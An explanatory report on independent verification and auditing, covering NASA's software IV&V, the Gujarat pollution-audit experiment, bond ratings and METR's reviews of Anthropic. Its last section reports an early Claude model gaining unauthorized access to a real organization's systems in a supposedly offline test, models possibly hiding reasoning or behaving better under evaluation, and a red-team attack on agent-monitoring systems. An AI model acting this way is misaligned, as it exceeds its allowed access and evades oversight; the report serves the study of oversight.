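The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Software did not cause the accident, but the investigations that followed covered how NASA checked the whole vehicle. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) recounts what happened next. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected when NASA managers suggested cutting back expensive software tests so late in the Shuttle's life. He warned that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. In January 1988, a council panel reported that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, was also doing the supposedly independent checks on it. The panel wanted to give that responsibility to organizations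 outside the Shuttle programme. A committee of the House of Representatives agreed, and in May 1988 NASA expanded a contract with the software company Intermetrics to do the work.

Intermetrics began the work with 40 people. By 1992 it had 24, at a cost of $3.2 million a year, while NASA spent well over $100 million a year on maintaining and upgrading the flight software. The Shuttle programme office nevertheless planned to end IV&V that October. It acknowledged that the checking had been valuable, but thought the software was now mature and the money could be better spent elsewhere. The office was able to plan this because the checkers were not financially independent of it.

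The council committee whose definitions of independence appear in the first section advised NASA against the plan. Its main evidence was 37 discrepancy reports, the formal records of software errors, that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted since 1988. Twelve described Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. The developers' own checks had missed these errors. Three more reports described errors with equally serious effects that could occur only in situations that NASA's procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits already ruled out.

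Four of the 12 errors concerned the boundary between IBM's main software and the backup software, written by Rockwell. One could have shut down all the Shuttle's main engines. The other three could have led to the loss of the Shuttle and its crew if the astronauts had needed the backup while aborting an ascent. The committee observed that each developer had an incentive to consider only its own component, whereas NASA had asked Intermetrics to examine all of them. The breadth of that assignment may have mattered as much as the checkers' independence. An IBM team with the same assignment and access to Rockwell's code might also have found these errors.

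The count has other limits. NASA rates severity by consequence alone, so some of the 12 errors may have been very unlikely to occur in flight. But the count also leaves out errors that the checkers and developers found or avoided by talking to each other, which both the developers and NASA staff said had happened. NASA had also asked the committee not to judge Intermetrics' performance. The members found this difficult because the case for IV&V depended partly on how capable the checkers were.

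The committee considered the cost small compared with the possible losses. NASA estimated that Endeavour, the Shuttle that replaced Challenger, cost about $2 billion. At $3.2 million a year, IV&V would have paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by 0.16 percentage points, even without counting the crew's lives. The committee did not think anyone could accurately estimate how much IV&V actually reduced the risk.

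NASA also could not have replaced the checkers quickly. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software, and the Intermetrics staff had worked on Shuttle systems for an average of 6.7 years. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had offered to take over part of the work, but it proposed to check only whether the developers followed their procedures, not the software itself.

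The National Research Council's final report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), described the Shuttle's arrangement as "modified" independent verification and validation (IV&V). The checkers worked for a separate company but took their direction and money from the same level of NASA as the developers. In "classical" IV&V, the checkers report to a part of the customer's organization that has no direct role in development. The US Navy did this for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and another check it. NASA's present programme is much closer to the classical form.

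### Who runs the programme and who pays for it

Congress had begun to create that programme before the committee first met, by requiring NASA in October 1991 to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish an IV&V facility. The facility, now named after the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson, was completed in the town of Fairmont in 1994. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a 2014 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, states that the programme answered to NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which does not build spacecraft. Of the programme's 273 staff, 224 were contractors.

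Each year, the chief engineer's office asked all NASA centres what software they were developing and selected the projects where a failure was most likely and would do the most damage. A board chaired by NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance then recommended which of these projects to fund, and the chief of safety decided. The board included representatives of the mission directorates, the parts of NASA that run the missions. The programme was therefore independent of each project but not of NASA as a whole. If the agency's leaders all wanted to save money or launch on time, Congress was the only outside body that could overrule them.

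The current rules keep most of this structure. According to *Tailoring IV&V project selections*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, a project that wants less IV&V than the rules require has to justify the request in writing. An advisory board reviews the request, and the chief of safety makes the final decision. Where IV&V is required, only the Fairmont facility provides it, and the facility is not funded from the project's budget.

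NASA sometimes lets a company that builds its software hire the contractor for independent verification and validation (IV&V). Because the checkers then work for the company, NASA loses direct access to them. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, the agency responds by appointing a team to watch the arrangement. The team attends meetings, reads the contractor's plan, and makes sure the analysis happens and the findings reach the right people. It doesn't normally analyse the software itself, and it may have to ask for the contractor's reports. Governments and the public face much the same problem when AI developers commission their own evaluations, but they usually have no such team.

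A separate budget protects the programme from project managers who want to save money, but Congress and NASA's leaders can still cut it. These were the budgets in the 2014 audit:

| Fiscal year | Facility and programme operations ($ million) | IV&V services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13.7 | 26.2 | 39.9 |
| 2012 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 39.1 |
| 2013 | 12.3 | 25.2 | 37.5 |
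| 2014 (budgeted) | 13.6 | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| 2015 (planned) | 12.3 | 18.7 | 31.0 |
| 2018 (planned) | 13.0 | 18.0 | 31.0 |

For 2014, NASA selected 17 projects that needed independent verification and validation (IV&V). The president's proposed budget would have paid for only nine. Congress added $7.8 million, which covered four more, including the OSIRIS-REx mission to an asteroid. The four left out were three Earth-observing satellites and a communications satellite. The cut planned for 2015 was to take $6.8 million from the checking itself and $1.3 million from facility and programme operations.

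Some of that cost was avoidable. The original grant made the university's research corporation responsible for the building's upkeep, but NASA had agreed to pay for it and had spent $82.8 million over 20 years on a building it did not own. In 2010 NASA paid $993,000 to replace the roof. The auditors estimated that it could save up to $9.7 million over four years by moving its staff out. The Times West Virginian responded with an editorial calling for a united effort to keep the programme in Fairmont because the programme was important to the local economy. Such local support may help protect the programme from cuts, but it also makes the programme harder to run cheaply.

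The facility appears to still be operating. In August 2026, NASA published a staff profile, *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*, and filed it under the facility's name.

### How the checkers work with a project

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out the programme's procedure. It would apply, for example, to a satellite that relies on a gyro, a sensor that tracks which way the craft is pointing, while it manoeuvres into its final orbit.

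The checkers start by listing what the software has to do and ranking each function by risk. The ranking combines how much harm a failure could do to safety or the mission with how likely the software is to contain hidden defects. Reaching orbit would rank near the top for this satellite. The developers can outnumber the checkers by a hundred to one or more, so the checkers can't examine everything. They use a plan to record which functions will get full, partial or no analysis. The plan also covers the schedule, the documents and systems the checkers need to see, and their rights to confidential information. The checkers revise the plan if the software or its risks change.

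They then check throughout the software's development whether it will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't, and respond properly when something goes wrong.

The checkers first examine the concept, including whether any software reused from earlier missions suits the new one. They then review the requirements, which define what the software must do. They read these as a set because each requirement can be correct while the set leaves something out. For example, they might notice that no requirement covers a gyro that sends a noisy signal. Once the project adds that requirement, they check that the design includes a way to filter out the noise, that the code implements the design correctly, and that the planned tests include a noisy signal. They may also run their own tests. They sometimes have to repeat an analysis because a later change can invalidate an earlier result.

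When the checkers find a problem, they write it up as an issue and rate its severity. Colleagues give issues in the two most serious categories an extra review before the project sees them, which should reduce false alarms. The issue then goes to the project's managers, engineers and safety staff. Under NASA's software assurance standard, the checkers should not need the developers' approval to send findings to the managers. OpenAI's 2025 sample contract gave evaluators less protection, but it governed publication, whereas NASA's checkers report to the people responsible for the mission and not to the public.

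The checkers track each issue until they or the project closes it. The project therefore has to deal with the issue, but it may not have to change the software. NASA's risk rules also allow managers to accept a known risk if they record their reasons and assumptions. In the Shuttle programme, a control board made the final decision on any software change, and the IV&V contractors took part in its meetings.

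The checkers' role in larger decisions is advisory too. At each major review, they assess whether the project has met the criteria for moving on and recommend whether it should proceed, but managers decide. None of these duties gives the programme the power to stop a launch, although a manager who launched with a serious issue unresolved would be doing so despite a written warning.

Independent checking that managers are free to ignore may work better at NASA than it would in AI. NASA owns the spacecraft and loses it if the software fails, so its managers have a strong reason to listen. An AI developer bears only part of the harm its model might do to other people, so it has less reason to act on the advice.

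### Two comparisons of projects with and without IV&V

The Shuttle's discrepancy reports show that independent checkers found serious errors, but not how the software would have turned out without those checkers. Two studies compared similar projects to try to answer this.

The first study came from the Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* reports the results, using data collected up to November 1981. The laboratory added an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team to two satellite ground-software projects and compared them with two similar projects that had started 16 or 17 months earlier. Projects of this kind took an average of eight staff-years and produced about 57,000 lines of new code. The IV&V team averaged just over one full-time person, peaked at three, and cost 16–18% as much as development. It checked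 the requirements and design, ran separate tests, and reported every problem it found, but did not fix any of them.

The laboratory had set targets in advance:

| Measure | Two projects without IV&V | Two projects with IV&V | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors as a share of recorded errors | – | 84–90% lower | 50% lower |
| Share of design errors involving several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% | 50% lower |
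| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% | 50% lower |
| Errors per 1,000 lines once in operation | – | Both above the usual 0.5–0.6 | Below the usual rate |
| Total cost | – | About 85% higher | Close to average |

The independent verification and validation (IV&V) team greatly reduced the number of misunderstood requirements that surfaced late in development. But it did not reduce complex design errors, and the software was no more reliable in operation. Page concluded that IV&V had been very expensive and had not improved the process. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the laboratory's paper on the same comparison, limits the negative conclusion to "these cases".

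Supporters of IV&V argue that it saves money because errors cost less to fix when found early. In the laboratory's data, an error found in operation did take 7 to 10 times as much effort to fix as one found during coding. But projects with IV&V still found nearly as many of their errors late as projects without it, so the savings didn't appear. The checkers' own hours account for only about a third of the extra cost. Most of the rest came from the developers, who needed about 30% more effort per line of code than usual for such projects, partly because they had to deal with the IV&V team. An AI evaluation can also cost more than the evaluator's fee, because the developer's staff have to answer questions, provide data and arrange access.

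Two projects with IV&V and two without are too few to separate the effect of IV&V from ordinary differences between projects. One of the IV&V projects had more errors per line before acceptance testing than one of the earlier projects (10.6 per 1,000 lines, compared with 7.9), so it may have been harder or had a weaker team. The laboratory was also trying IV&V for the first time, and Page acknowledged many mistakes. Page expected IV&V to become worthwhile on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, or half that size for flight software, which has to be more reliable.

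The checkers were not fully independent either. They worked for the same company as the developers, Computer Sciences Corporation, though in a different part of it, and so did Page. In the council's terms, the study tested something close to internal IV&V, so its results are weak evidence about the Fairmont programme. But they suggest that a second team can add considerable cost without making the product better. The company and the laboratory had hoped for a success, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

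The second study had a stronger design. NASA's Langley Research Center paid researchers at Virginia Tech to test the claims for IV&V. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), they gave two development groups the same requirements and assigned an IV&V team to only one of them. The group with IV&V found errors earlier and fixed them significantly faster. Its finished software was also substantially more robust in a test of whether it worked correctly.

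Both groups built the same product, so a difference in task difficulty can't explain the result, though it might in the Goddard comparison. But with only one group on each side, a statistical test can show that their errors differed by more than chance would explain without showing that the IV&V team caused the difference. One group may simply have had better programmers, and the researchers would have needed many pairs of groups to rule this out. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (Arthur, Gupta and colleagues, 1996) and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) appear to describe the same experiment, so the three publications probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

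Both studies found that checkers can reveal some errors earlier, but their findings differ on whether the final product is better. The difference may be due to how well the developers and checkers worked together. Page called the Goddard experiment a "management headache", with two teams bringing complaints and conflicts to the same manager. Another Virginia Tech report, *Anticipating and Mitigating the Professional Challenge to Independent Verification and Validation* (1998), divides the human side of IV&V into four phases: denial, anger, cooperation and dependence. If developers commonly resist at first, a short engagement may end before the checkers become useful. The risk in the last phase is that developers will check their own work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

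### Projects that missed out, and missions that went wrong

IV&V can only help the projects that receive it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not made sure that all its software projects were assessed for IV&V. The agency had never given the Fairmont facility a complete list of them. The facility's staff tried to compile one by contacting NASA's centres and searching the agency's websites, but that list was also incomplete. NASA's contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for it, omitted the IV&V requirement.

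The auditors gave the example of a $72 million laboratory for burning fuels and studying fluids aboard the International Space Station. The project's managers did not assess whether it needed IV&V until the auditors raised the matter, and then concluded that it did. In the earlier calculation's terms, the checkers' detection rate for such a project had been zero, however skilled and independent they were. NASA agreed with the intent of the auditors' recommendations and added the requirement to JPL's next contract.

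By 2014, the selection process had improved. The Office of Inspector General found that NASA now identified the right projects to check but couldn't afford to check them all. It also found that NASA did not properly record the risk it accepted when it left a project unchecked. NASA agreed to start recording that risk.

One of those projects was TDRS-K, a satellite that relays communications between other spacecraft and the ground. NASA identified its software as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but did not have the money. The project's managers arranged for people who had not developed the software to do some extra checking. This gave the checkers technical independence, but the project still controlled their work and budget. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro interfere with the satellite's operations, which caused trouble reaching the proper orbit. Controllers fixed the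 problem by sending up new software.

The auditors confirmed that the IV&V programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro. They also acknowledged that IV&V might not have found the fault, so the case can't show that full independence would have worked better than the project's own arrangement. But a shortage of money did leave a known high-risk function without IV&V. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was among the four projects that received no IV&V funding in 2014.

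NASA's handbook mentions two more serious failures, both in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because of a unit conversion error, and Mars Polar Lander because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The handbook presents both losses as preventable by rigorous IV&V, but this is a judgement made in hindsight, not evidence of how IV&V performed. JPL managed both missions, and its contract still lacked the IV&V requirement in 2003, so the missions were probably not contractually required to have it. The handbook's third example is the 1996 loss of Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket, which was not a NASA mission.

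The clearest case of an error that the checkers missed came in May 1992, on Endeavour's first flight. The crew were trying to reach and repair a stranded communications satellite when the software that calculated the Shuttle's approach failed to settle on an answer, because it stored the Shuttle's position and velocity more precisely than the limits it compared them with. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers found a way to send a suitable value from the ground.

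The error had entered the software in its latest update, which changed 5.4% of the code. Intermetrics had been checking Shuttle software for four years by then, but it concentrated on ascent and descent and looked at other parts only when the Shuttle programme raised a pressing concern. The faulty calculation ran in orbit, so the checkers may never have examined it closely. Two months later, the National Research Council committee cited the incident as a warning that mature software can still contain critical errors and a reason to keep IV&V. The incident was also a reason to give the checkers enough people to cover the whole flight.

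## When the audited party pays the auditor

NASA pays its software checkers from a budget that the projects don't control. In most audit markets, the organization under review chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories were randomly assigned either to keep the usual arrangement or to get auditors they had neither chosen nor paid.

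### The old system in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to keep industrial waste out of an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting factories to get outside environmental audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, supported the later experiment.)

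Each factory in the category studied hired a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

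Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and both they and the auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them, but they lost.

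### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
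- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

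Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated the readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, so comparing the two sets of readings shows what they did when they expected nobody to check.

### What the auditors reported

The clearest signs of false reporting were in the readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat readings put only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had been doing just enough to comply, the repeat readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

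The results for all the pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates, were as follows:

| Share of readings within the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. These figures also give a real-world estimate of sr, the first section's term for the chance that an evaluator both finds a danger and reports it. Under the old system, auditors should have reported 44.3% of readings as above the limit but reported only 15.5%, so sr was about 0.35, assuming that they never overstated pollution. Under the new system, sr was about 0.86. The chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really above it fell from 34% to 8%.

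The new system changed how individual firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new one. This supports the view that independence depends on the arrangement rather than on the evaluator. A similar comparison that also took account of the repeat readings found a difference in the same direction, but it used far less data and chance could explain the result (p = 0.12).

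Factories cleaning up for audits can't explain most of the false reports. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced, so a factory could have run its filters properly only on audit days, much as an AI model might behave better when it recognizes a test. An honest auditor would then have recorded a misleadingly low reading. But factories under the new system also knew when their auditors were coming, and those auditors' readings nearly matched the repeat readings.

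Around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the share did not differ significantly between the old and new systems. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system, the factories that submitted no audit included some of the dirtiest.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction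 fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them. An independent AI evaluation may likewise do little to change a developer's conduct if nobody with power over the developer responds to it.

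The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the experiment can't isolate independence

Every factory under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Only random assignment and central payment made the auditors independent of the factories. Repeat readings and accuracy pay made them answerable for their work, and a regulator could in principle impose both on auditors whom the factories still hired. The flat fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so auditors could afford to take the measurements.

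To test every combination of the four changes, the researchers would have had to split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, with too few in each group for useful estimates. They also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. An auditor with a generous fixed fee but no checks could keep the money and still invent the readings. Checks alone might not help much if the factories still hired the auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If auditors were randomly assigned at the old price, the fee would not have covered the laboratory tests. If this reasoning is right, the effect of independence depends on the checks and funding that come with it.

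Duflo and colleagues found some evidence about the separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. They also found tentative evidence that an auditor reported more accurately at factories under the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of the auditor's clients. Both results suggest that checks and incentives mattered in addition to independence. But the bonus can't account for the whole improvement, because reporting had already changed in the first year, before the bonus began.

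AI evaluators could copy the random assignment more easily than the repeat readings. The colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, and the researchers could reasonably treat the colleges' readings as the truth. AI evaluators have no such reference reading, because their results depend so much on elicitation. A bonus for matching a second evaluator could therefore reward both for missing the same danger.

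### What India adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to approve them because it had created the audit system. They took effect across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. Yet 3ie found that in 2019 the regulator still had no programme of on-site rechecks, and its own officials were reviewing the audit reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

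Gujarat had thus made its auditors more independent without adding the checks, which is close to the comparison the experiment lacked. But without repeat readings, the regulator could not directly tell whether the auditors were still accurate. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a later measurement of the auditors' accuracy or a repeat of the experiment elsewhere. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar reforms but made no changes.

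India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules. They require random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or companies they have a financial interest in. But the rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will need pooled fees and re-audits by regulators.

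If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur object that this leaves the auditors with only an advisory role. They also point out that nobody has to publish the audit reports. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, nonetheless said in June 2026 that the audits would help ensure compliance with environmental standards, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

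### When a rating agency changed who paid

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A company that issues a bond borrows money from investors, and a rating agency grades how likely the company is to repay. A better grade lets the company borrow at a lower interest rate. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study what happened when S&P switched to charging issuers.

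They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If S and M are the average ratings from S&P and Moody's, their estimate of the effect is essentially

(S − M) after the switch − (S − M) before it.

Companies' finances or the economy could have changed after S&P began charging bond issuers in 1974, so comparing its ratings before and after would not have been enough. Such changes should affect both agencies' ratings of a bond, so subtracting Moody's rating from S&P's cancels them out. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, and afterwards they rose until the two matched.

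In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. The increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as those with weaker credit. If S&P had become more generous overall, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

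The study provides good evidence that S&P gave some bonds better ratings because issuers had started paying. But it covers only one switch by one agency, and something else could have changed at S&P in the same year. It also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too strict when investors paid. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, offers some evidence on accuracy. He found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often, which suggests that the better ratings did not reflect safer debt.

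Making investors pay again might not remove the bias, because they have interests too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which the investor client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating. A flat fee from a common pool, as in Gujarat and in proposals for an AI assessment fund, reduces this problem because the auditor earns the same whatever it reports.

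### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors' need to protect their reputations may limit the influence of fees, but it doesn't always prevent it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarizes the argument, made by defenders of the usual arrangement, that rating agencies depend so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee would be worth risking it. This is plausible for a large agency with thousands of clients, and it may explain why S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category on average and not at all for some bonds. But S&P had a valuable reputation in 1974, and its ratings still rose where the conflict of interest was greatest.

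Rating agencies should be easier to discipline than pollution auditors, because defaults eventually expose bad ratings. Investors do seem to doubt the ratings of companies that have long relationships with their agencies. Mählmann found that they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings alone would justify. But the companies still had better ratings than those with shorter relationships, so investors' doubts did not remove the advantage.

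In Gujarat, reputation kept only a few auditors accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had hired under the old system. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution on average than the repeat readings showed, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no bias. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good.

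An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with so few firms, the difference could be due to chance. Factories with the more accurate auditor also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close or install new equipment. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to convince the regulator that they would comply, while dirtier ones bought cheaper, more lenient reports. Honest auditors could therefore stay in business while others kept selling lenient reports.

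Random assignment removes the reward for being lenient, but also the commercial reward for being accurate, because clients can no longer choose an auditor for its reputation. Repeat checks, pay for accuracy or the threat of exclusion therefore matter more. Random assignment can also waste expertise if assignments change too often. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as NASA's Shuttle checkers did. Mählmann's results are a reason not to let such relationships continue indefinitely.

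AI developers that choose their own evaluators may divide as Gujarat's factories did, with those confident in their models hiring strict evaluators and the others hiring lenient ones.

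## METR's assessments of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose METR to review its safety work, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so it can't lose a fee over a critical report, though it could lose access to Anthropic's records and staff. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of the company's internal monitoring, and a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Over that period, Anthropic showed METR more information and gave up its power to block METR's reports, but it also began to remove much more of the evidence from those reports.

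### The organization

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. It says its purpose is to work out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its website lists 27 technical staff. Most of its income comes from donations, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to its *Updates* list, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of AI companies' models ("significant free tokens") for its evaluations, research and engineering.

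METR promises to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

### The first review

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, it might weaken safety research or poison a future model's training data. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

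METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this argument. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, but ran no new tests. It also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To catch false answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those responses.

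Anthropic first believed, and said, that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning may teach a model to leave out its real reasons, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who monitor it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

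An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor problems, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR still thought that Opus 4 could pursue bad goals without writing them down, and that evaluation awareness might have distorted Anthropic's tests more than the company acknowledged. It also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how difficult some forms of sabotage would be. But it agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous.

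Because the two organizations had a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before METR published it, but changed nothing. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR found them small and reasonable, since the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. Only the redactions about training compute and the differences between models affected METR's assessment. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had shared on these points. METR could not directly check the compute figures.

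### Sharper criticism in 2026

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also acknowledged that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

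Neither organization knew then that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems in January, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but had overlooked some that belonged in the search. The incident came to light after Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

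The January incident shows that an evaluator who relies on a developer's records can miss whatever the developer has missed. It doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, because it happened in testing. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share the records with reviewers. Anthropic found the gap by preparing records for METR to read, which fits the US Air Force's experience that developers do better work when a capable checking team is present.

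Later in March, METR published the results of a more practical exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities that a review of documents would probably have missed.

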